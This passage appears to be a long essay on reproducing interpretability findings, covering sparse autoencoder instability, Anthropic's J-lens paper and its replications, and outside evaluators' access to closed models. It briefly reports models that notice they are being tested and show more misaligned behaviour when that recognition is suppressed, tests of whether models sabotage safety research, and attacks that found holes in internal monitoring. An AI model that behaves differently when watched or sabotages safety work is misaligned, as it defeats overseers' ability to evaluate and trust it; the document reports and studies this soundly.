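Take a small network that decides whether exactly one of two switches is on. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when a switch is on and 0 when it is off, and suppose that one layer stores $a$, $b$ and their product $ab$. The next layer outputs $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 when exactly one switch is on. One researcher says that the network checks whether at least one switch is on and then subtracts the case where both are. Another says that it adds two cases, "only the first" and "only the second":

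$$\underbrace{(a+b-ab)}_{\text{at least one}} - \underbrace{ab}_{\text{both}} \;=\; \underbrace{(a-ab)}_{\text{only the first}} + \underbrace{(b-ab)}_{\text{only the second}}$$

All four quantities are simple combinations of what the layer stores, so each researcher can find their own two. Steering won't settle the argument either, because raising "at least one" by 1 while keeping "both" fixed raises the output by 1, and so does raising "only the first" while keeping "only the second" fixed. The researchers could publish two different diagrams of the network, each with supporting experiments. Both diagrams could be right, but the experiments wouldn't support a claim that the network uses one method instead of the other.

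Real networks provide more evidence than this, such as how earlier layers compute each quantity, which may favour one explanation. But sparse autoencoders have a similar problem in practice. The features they learn depend on the random seed, and many different lists of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

This is another reason to make claims about what a feature does rather than about its number in a particular autoencoder. Two teams can each use their own autoencoder to test whether suppressing a "Texas" feature changes the capital the model names. If the prediction succeeds with one autoencoder and fails with the other, they can investigate the difference on the same model.

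A sensible label isn't enough to show that a feature is real, either. Ladner and Althoff mention a study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. As with the saliency maps, researchers should check that a method gives worse results when there is nothing to find.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether explanations survive small changes in wording. They used public sparse autoencoders and transcoders for open models from five families, with at most about two billion parameters per model. They listed the 20 most active features for each sentence before and after a paraphrase, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so a score of 1 means the lists are identical.

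Replacing a single word with a synonym gave an average score of 0.37 for the GPT-2 autoencoder and 0.78 for the one from Gemma 2 2B. Two lists of 20 features with a score of 0.37 share about 11. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the scores fell to 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, rephrasing changed a sentence's main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, which would mislead someone who screens requests by reading features.

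Some of the changes in features may reflect changes in the model rather than errors in the autoencoders, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word paraphrases. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change a sentence's meaning, especially for a word like "culture".

To study the autoencoders' errors separately, Ladner and Althoff tried to prove limits on them for a whole region of possible activations. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the region around a sentence and its paraphrases, they look for a bound $\delta$ such that

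$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathrm{SAE}(h)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and the left side is the largest error in any single number. Searching for bad cases shows that the worst error is at least a certain size. A formal verifier, a program that reasons about every point in the region at once, proves that it can't exceed another. In GPT-2, both limits tended to rise in later layers, so the growing error isn't just a result of cautious proofs.

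Training the GPT-2 autoencoder to account for these errors cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, there were only two or three of the top 20 features that Ladner and Althoff could prove would survive every change in the region. The proofs cover the worst case, and the region includes mixtures of activations that real sentences may never produce, so ordinary paraphrases could leave many more features unchanged. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, and the verifiers can't yet handle a complete language model, even one as small as GPT-2.

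## What authors can release when the model stays private

The failed test of concept injection on Llama was hard to interpret, partly because the researcher had to use different injection code from Anthropic's and guess which layers to try. Anthropic could have removed both problems without releasing Claude's weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish code, prompts and settings. The best way to judge such a release is by what it lets other people do. An interactive graph of Claude's features lets readers dispute a label, while code that runs on an open model also lets them test the method itself, including in cases its inventors didn't try.

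Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the "J-space" is a good case to study because it makes large claims about closed models, it came with working code, and outsiders have since tried its method on dozens of open models.

### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) starts from the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. This works fairly well near the end of the model. Earlier layers may store the same information in different directions, in which case the logit lens returns gibberish. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the earlier activation into the form the final layer uses.

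The translation comes from derivatives. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to it alters the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier one does. On a single prompt, it mixes what the activation generally inclines the model to say with whatever the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps mainly the general part:

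$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

where $\text{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step and $W_U$ contains one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

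Each token also gets a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, which is the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can steer with this direction, remove it, or swap it for another. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, read off the activation's two coordinates $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and exchange them:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

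Here $\sigma$ switches the two entries. If the coordinates were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap would subtract four times the "spider" direction and add four times the "ant" direction, without changing the rest of the activation.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions can usually describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a sum of only a few token directions, typically up to 25, can describe without negative weights.

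### What Anthropic claims about Claude

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared store that many brain systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has a similar function in Claude, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One claim is that Claude reports what is in its J-space. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude said "Soccer", but after the researchers swapped soccer for rugby in the J-space, it said "Rugby". To test whether this effect is specific to the J-space, they took ordinary concept vectors, like those in the concept-injection experiment, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part had only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new item among Claude's top five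 answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

Claude also seems to reason with these representations. When prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answers "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appears in the J-lens. Replacing the "spider" representation with one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

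A similar experiment bears on the dispute over rhyme planning. After a line ending in "night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word therefore affected the word before it, which is evidence of backward planning in Claude. But the researchers made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show whether the line break matters.

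The most distinctive claim is that Claude uses the J-space selectively, for flexible tasks and not for routine ones. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude handled a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten most active directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

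The paper divides Claude's layers into three bands. The J-lens shows little that makes sense in roughly the first third. The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and the last few layers represent the next token.

Success rates help readers interpret the examples. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a single swap of "France" for "China" that changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the paper's full test of such swaps, 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words poorly. Someone replicating the claim from the summary alone might expect nearly every swap to work, and could mistake a 40% success rate for a failed replication.

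### What came with the paper

Fitting a J-lens requires derivatives through the model, so nobody outside Anthropic can fit one for Claude. Anthropic released several things that help with other models:

- Code for fitting and applying the lens, in a repository called *jacobian-lens*, which Anthropic describes as a reference implementation that it doesn't maintain.
- The prompts for the main experiments and for the comparisons with other lenses.
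- Pseudocode, and tests of how the results change with different versions of the method.
- A demonstration on Neuronpedia, where anyone can apply the lens to open models.
- Three invited commentaries, one of which includes a replication.

The pseudocode and the appendix on variants clarify details that the main formula leaves unclear. "The average over $t$ and $t' \ge t$" could mean that every pair of positions counts equally, or that the researchers first average over the later positions for each $t$, which would give far more weight to positions near the end of a passage. The pseudocode counts every pair equally, up to a constant factor that the rescaling step removes. In the main text, the derivatives run to the final layer, but according to the appendix, the lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier because the last layer can add noise. Someone working only from the main formula would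 therefore build a slightly different lens, though Anthropic tested both versions and found similar results.

The release doesn't include the fitted lens for Claude or a random sample of its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues say that some readouts make no sense to them and that they haven't measured systematically how often this happens. Publishing the top ten tokens at a few thousand randomly chosen positions would let outsiders estimate the rate. The fitted matrices would reveal the width of Claude's residual stream, which Anthropic may want to keep secret, but a list of tokens wouldn't.

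The commentaries are in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They questioned Anthropic while the paper was still changing, and after the first draft of their commentary, Anthropic added analyses of a point they had raised. Invited critics can therefore prompt new experiments on a closed model, if the developer is willing to run them. In the second commentary, four researchers on AI consciousness consider whether the results show that Claude has a global workspace, and what that would mean for its consciousness and moral status.

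### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used 25 passages of 128 tokens, mostly from The Pile, and skipped the first four tokens of each because their activations were unusually large. Their results were mixed:

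| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Blocks of similar layers, less clean than in Claude |
| Multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts this as a success |
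| Two-step facts | Swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect; swapping the answer did better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step facts is the most informative. Suppose a question leads from champagne to France to Paris. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" could change the answer only because it partly swaps "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in Claude by making each swap at different depths. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if Claude works out the country first. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment doesn't rule out overlap. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with simply related pairs like France and Paris.

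He says he has replicated the paper's core claims, by which he mainly means that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives a useful, imperfect view of it. The results give that claim some support, but the tests he lists don't cover selectivity, the claim that most distinguishes a workspace from an ordinary set of useful directions. The poetry and arithmetic demonstrations, two of the paper's most striking, failed to replicate, and he can't tell whether the cause is Qwen's weaker abilities or a mistake by his team.

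Although Nanda works for a competitor, Anthropic invited his commentary, shared a draft in advance and hosts the result, so readers might expect a favourable account. That makes it important that he reports these failures and gives enough detail for others to see where his evidence is weak.

His team also found something that wasn't in the paper. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and these appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a poem in rhyme. The result is preliminary, since removing the same directions had little effect. Still, it shows that researchers can find things in an open model that they can't find in the original, because the J-lens can only identify concepts that have their own token.

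### Retests with and without Anthropic's code

Fitting the J-lens takes little compute, which probably explains why so many people have tried it. Each passage needs one backward pass (a computation of derivatives) for each dimension of the residual stream, so ten passages need 35,840 backward passes for a model with 3,584 dimensions. The passages are short, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the logit lens. Nanda's team also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four passages. This took about an hour on eight high-end graphics cards, and the lens seemed reasonable, although they did few checks.

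Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for 36 open models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers can download them from a collection called *jacobian lens*. Neuronpedia's staff noticed that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and work better over fewer layers. A replicator who copied the layer range used for Claude might therefore get nonsense and wrongly conclude that the method fails.

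In *jspace lenses*, the independent developer solarkyle published lenses for five open models, along with the exact revision of each model, the number of passages used and records of individual test runs. Other researchers can use the revision to load the same weights, fit a new lens and compare it with the published one. The records include 500 trivia questions per model, so people can reanalyse the results without running the models.

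*J-Space* (2026), an article by an outside user, repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top token in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while in the logit lens "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens finds intermediate steps earlier, but the result comes from one prompt. The article also reports no swap on Gemma, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses the representation.

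The most detailed retest is *JLence*, which its developer wrote from scratch and ran on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. It covers two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and follows a blog post about the method instead of Anthropic's code. The developer reports that five of six findings reproduced. That count is generous, because one of the five is a check that the code works and another is a set of anecdotes about what the models "want". The other three are more substantial:

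- On a question that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, the J-lens ranked "Paris" highly many layers before the logit lens did, in all four models.
- Swapping "France" for "China" changed answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.
- The J-lens's agreement with the model's own prediction rose slowly through the middle layers and sharply at the end.

*JLence* also tested whether the country swap affects questions about Germany, which it shouldn't. When asked for Germany's capital, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen still answered Berlin, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma gave Beijing a probability of 0.72. The swap in Gemma therefore seems to turn European countries in general into China. Without the question about Germany, the Gemma swap would have looked like the project's cleanest success.

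The sixth finding, selectivity, did not replicate. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, but it also made them continue the passage in French. When the developer removed 40 J-space directions from Gemma, scores on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% after removing random directions. Scores on routine tasks fell by 17.4% after removing the J-space directions and 42.9% after removing random ones. If the J-space were specifically for reasoning, removing it should have hurt reasoning much more than removing random directions did.

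The developer thinks selectivity appears only in much larger models. That could be right, but the experiments differ in more than model size. Anthropic removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output, whereas *JLence* removed one fixed set from Gemma for every input. For the language swap, Anthropic changed only the tokens of the question, so anyone comparing the results should first check which tokens *JLence* changes. Running Anthropic's code and prompts on the same Gemma model would separate the effect of the method from that of size.

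Model size seems to affect some results, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with it. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tried the method on a small model from 2019. Its author adapted the code to run on an ordinary processor and checked it in two ways. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, as it should, and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the activations to within about one part in a million. *JLence* ran similar checks. These checks make a wrong Jacobian an unlikely cause of a failed replication, though they don't rule out mistakes in later steps.

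### Whether open models have the three bands

The writer Erik Hoel argues against the comparison with a global workspace. According to a summary in the newsletter axrlab, he thinks Anthropic dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept mainly those associated with being able to report something. He also points out that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. His most testable objection is that open models, analysed with Anthropic's own code, show no clear division into three bands of layers.

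Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same content, and that they drew the boundary between the workspace and the last layers somewhat after the fact. They also warn that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that showing only 25 layers makes them look sharper. Nanda found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen instead of three. *JLence* reports three zones, but its evidence is weak. The lens's agreement with the model's output normally starts near zero and must reach 100% in the last layer, and almost any curve between those points can be divided into three.

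Hoel's objection therefore seems right about open models, at least for sharp boundaries. It weakens the claims about reports and reasoning less, because they depend on swaps and would hold even if the bands were blurred. Whether it counts against the claim about Claude depends on how general that claim is. The paper's title refers to language models in general, but the experiments cover only Claude, and the discussion leaves smaller models for future work. Hoel's result would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic had named the open models in which it expected to find three bands.

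The best evidence for the first boundary doesn't use the J-lens at all, so outsiders could test it without arguing about the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a blend of two country names, mixing the vectors $e_A$ and $e_B$ that represent them at the input:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They then measured where the activation $h(\alpha)$ at each layer fell on the line between the two pure cases:

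$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}$$

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly as $\alpha$ increased. From about 38% of the way through the model, $s$ stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. Repeating this test requires only an open-weight model and ordinary activations. If open models showed the same jump at a consistent depth, there would be a real boundary there, even if the J-lens locates it inaccurately.

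### The test with faint images

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a similar experiment with pictures. People tend either to become aware of a faint image or not, and their brain activity jumps when they do. Dehaene and Naccache call this jump ignition and regard it as a sign of conscious access. They suggest looking for it in a model by showing an image at different levels of contrast. The response of the early layers should rise gradually with contrast, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. Anthropic later added an experiment with blended country names that addresses part of this, but it uses words and an artificial input.

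An outsider could probably run the image test today. The Gemma 4 models accept images, and solarkyle has published lenses for three of the official versions. A researcher could show the model a spider at twenty levels of contrast, ask what the picture shows, and record the J-lens score for "spider" at every layer. Several details need care:

- The published lenses come from Wikipedia text, so the researcher should first confirm that they name objects in clear pictures.
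- A separate network may process the image before the language model does, and it could produce the jump by itself. The researcher should measure its output too.
- A token's rank can jump thousands of places after a small change in its score, so the analysis should use the scores.
- The same image normally gives the same activations each time. To see whether responses at the threshold split into two groups, the researcher would need many different pictures or added noise.

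A jump in Gemma would show that the test works, but not that Claude has a jump too. Anthropic could then run the same images and code on Claude.

### How the release affects who can replicate

The *circuit-tracer* library, released in May 2025, requires trained transcoders for each model, so researchers have mostly used it on the few small models that have them. The J-lens doesn't require transcoders, and anyone who can compute derivatives through a model can fit a J-lens to it.

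Natural language autoencoders are another expensive case. One network describes an activation in ordinary text, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The descriptions can express ideas that have no single token, but they may include things that aren't in the activation. The autoencoders also cost much more to train than a J-lens. Neuronpedia hosts one that Andy Xu trained for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked for simple concepts, but Neuronpedia's staff couldn't get it to show poetry planning. A negative result on such a small model is weak evidence about Claude, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the test on a large model.

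Anthropic doesn't maintain its J-lens repository, and a future update to the software it depends on could break it or change its results. *JLence* lists the versions it used, which is easy to do and lets others rebuild the same setup later. A small saved example, with an input and the expected readout on a particular open model, would let users check whether their copy still works.

Even a study of an open model can depend on a closed one. Gurnee and colleagues used a language model to judge whether Claude's answers described experiences, and Nanda's team used one to judge whether Qwen had recognised a pun. If the grader is closed, its developer can change or retire it. Publishing the instructions, the grader's version and every graded answer solves most of this problem, because people or another model can then regrade the answers. Gurnee and colleagues' paper includes its full rubrics and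 some example answers. With all the answers, readers could check whether the conclusion holds with a stricter grader.

### What to ask of authors

Conferences ask for less than this. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, recognises in its author checklist that access to closed models may be limited, but says that other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". That wording is loose enough that a developer could point to an API, which lets others verify claims about outputs but not about features. Authors may also answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify it, and a company that publishes on its own website doesn't have to fill in the checklist.

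Under a more useful rule, authors would say which claims outsiders can check and how. For the J-space, Anthropic could say that anyone can test the method on open models, that readers can judge the published readouts, and that only Anthropic can confirm the success rates for Claude.

Releasing most of the items below would take a developer little effort and reveal nothing about how it trained the model. The developer can report layer positions as percentages of depth, as the J-space paper does, to hide the number of layers. Sample activations are the most sensitive item, and the developer can release token lists or scores instead.

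| What to release | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including those for control conditions | Whether the effect survives on the original inputs in an open model, and whether the examples were typical |
| Results at every layer and token position tested | Whether a replication looked in the right place, and how much the result depends on the best setting |
| Steering strengths, with their units | Whether a failed replication pushed too weakly or too hard |
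| Baselines: probabilities before steering, and results for random directions | Whether an effect is large, and whether any strong push would produce it |
| Random seeds and the text used to fit the tool | Whether a second fit gives the same features or readouts |
| Activations, scores or readouts at random positions | How often the labels make sense outside the chosen examples |
| Failures, with the number of attempts | What success rate a replication should expect |
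| Code, tested on a named revision of an open model, with expected output | Whether a new implementation is correct before anyone interprets its results |
| The grader's version and instructions, with all graded answers | Whether another grader reaches the same conclusion |

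## Inspection by outsiders inside the company

Others can use a developer's published prompts and code to test its methods on open models, but they can't confirm how often an experiment works in a closed model such as Claude. The remaining option is for the developer to let chosen outsiders test the original model without releasing its weights to them, which researchers call structured access. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to have outside evaluators work on their premises, mostly to judge safety rather than to repeat interpretability experiments.

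### Where the proposals came from

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access outside safety researchers need. They sort access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and "meta" access to information such as training data, training snapshots and architecture details. Reading a feature's activation is inspecting, and steering is modifying. Modifying doesn't require inspecting, since a researcher can ablate part of a model without seeing the values that were there before.

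One study coded 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 used in-house models, 9 used open models and 2 used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, which isn't surprising. The search started from papers by five AI organisations, so these figures probably overstate the share of work done in-house.

The interviewees agreed that interpretability needs more access than other research, and one said "you'd need everything". They disagreed about whether a developer could hide the model's internal values from researchers. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model matter without seeing any activations. Another expected any service that allowed this to reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

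Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer a "research API" that provides more information about each model, output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. These core features don't let researchers read a model's activations or steer it. The omission was easier to defend in 2023, before the studies of Claude, when interviewees considered interpretability methods too immature for the largest models.

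Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's outputs. White-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and internal test results helps them decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems with a few prompts is much weaker evidence than finding none in a search of the model's internals.

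Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much without many more experiments. Ivanov, who discusses the case on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals. Anthropic had that access, which it needed to suppress one direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests. Suppressing it moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

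Auditors still need to examine a model's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system being examined and lets auditors choose new inputs. The paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

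### Three ways to run the test

The developer could extend an ordinary API into a research API that returns activations or accepts steering instructions, as the National Deep Inference Fabric already does for open-weight models. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the API could return one number per token, the feature's activation, instead of a whole vector of activations. Outsiders could then measure the feature's specificity and sensitivity on any text, while the developer would reveal very little about the architecture. If the API also accepted a feature number and a strength, they could test steering at ordinary values and compare the results with those from steering random features.

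Users would have to trust that the service runs the model named in the paper and returns what it claims to. They could check part of this if it returned the full last-layer vector $z$. As the fidelity studies showed, the log-odds of two tokens equal $z \cdot v$ for a fixed $v$. If $z$ has $d$ entries, a user could collect $z$ and the log-odds for somewhat more than $d$ prompts, solve for $v$, and predict the log-odds on new prompts. Accurate predictions would show that the vectors match the probabilities. They wouldn't show that vectors returned from the middle layers are genuine, or that the model is the same Claude as in the paper.

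A visitor working under supervision on company machines could use the developer's own model, autoencoder and code, so this form of inspection lets them verify the most. For the Dallas prompt, they could recompute the graph, try fifty other cities, and look at the graphs that gave no insight. They could also check whether the code does what the paper describes, which matters because Jacopin found several errors of that kind in his own public code. The visitor still has to trust that the developer has supplied the right checkpoint and all the relevant records, and everyone else has to trust the visitor.

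Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, in which auditors write their code against mock pieces of the system and the developer then runs it on the real one. For interpretability, an open model could serve as the mock. An outside researcher could debug the concept-injection experiment on Llama, settle the 50 words, the injection strengths and the grading rules, and send everything to Anthropic to run. The researcher would not have access to the weights, and the analysis would be settled before anyone saw the results.

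The developer would have to read the code before running it, since a program with access to the weights could print them. The developer would therefore know the test in advance. The outsider must also trust the developer to run the code unchanged, on the right model, and to return every result. It would be hard to catch a developer that ran the code five times and returned only the best run.

### Who had access by late 2026

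Published outside assessments of closed models have mostly relied on behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants at an AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed what OpenAI gave it to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The list included raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, but no activations. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, written answers and interviews. METR checked Anthropic's argument and did not take its own measurements inside Claude.

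There appears to be no published case, as of November 2026, of an outside body repeating a feature or circuit finding on a closed model's activations. (Nanda's replication of the J-space results used an open model.)

The pledges of September 2026 could change this. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. Anthropic acted first, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

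Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to the outside evaluators at Anthropic. The restriction on architecture could seriously hinder checks of interpretability results, because the length of an activation vector and the number of layers are part of the architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

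OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Their terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training data and records, with queries to selected models and checkpoints | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including samples from checkpoints | Not stated in OpenAI's description of the task |
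| Transluce | Alignment evaluations, transcripts, and several models with raw chain of thought | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on model internals. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (2026), Goodfire's access includes internal signals from training runs, which it will use to look for known risks and unexpected behaviour. This is a new investigation for OpenAI's benefit, and it wouldn't show whether the features OpenAI published for GPT-4 can be reproduced.

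Altman had promised "employee-like access", and the agreements fall short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that its six-week pilot isn't comparable to that level of access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show someone checking an interpretability result how many attempts preceded the published example. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment.

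All of this is voluntary. OpenAI links the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) notes, but that accord isn't legally enforceable either.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but the wording is probably broad enough to cover a service that returns activations. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A dispute over whether Haiku plans its rhymes would therefore qualify only if it mattered to compliance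 or systemic risk.

### Theft, cost and friendly reviewers

Every extra form of access exposes more of the company's system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes a scale of access on which stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, resources aside. Each evaluator also gives thieves another target. In its *Updates*, METR reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

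Precautions can reduce the risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what, and Transluce will work on OpenAI's premises and devices. For interpretability, a better safeguard is to return less data, since a thief could do very little with one number per token.

Cost is a weaker objection to reproducing a single result than to running a general research service. Bucknall and Trager warn that strong security could slow a commercial API, and suggest running the research service separately. Building and supporting such a service would take engineers, but running one existing feature on ten thousand new passages needs little computing, and the developer has already paid for the autoencoder.

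The worry that developers will choose friendly reviewers is harder to address. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has authorised. Financial ties can also put pressure on reviewers. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (2026), and Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot. Goodfire is a more awkward case, because OpenAI reportedly discussed buying it for more than $5 billion and Anthropic has invested $1 million in it.

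None of this shows that a reviewer has been lenient. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and publicly reported finding several new vulnerabilities. But a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could decide who gets access. This would help if the company didn't appoint the board.

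Confidentiality also prevents readers from checking the inspectors' work. OpenAI had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers can learn how much is missing but not what it contained.

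### What an inspector's confirmation is worth

A competent inspection of the original model is much better evidence than a test on a mediocre stand-in, because it doesn't require assuming that the finding carries over between models. Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.7 in the finding, and an inspector would confirm a true finding with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, as before, a confirmation raises the reader's belief to 0.96 and a failure lowers it to about 0.11. A failure on the mediocre stand-in lowered it only to 0.60.

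These figures assume that readers hear about the inspection either way. Suppose instead that a developer invites five independent inspectors and only confirmations reach the public. The probability that at least one of them confirms a false finding is

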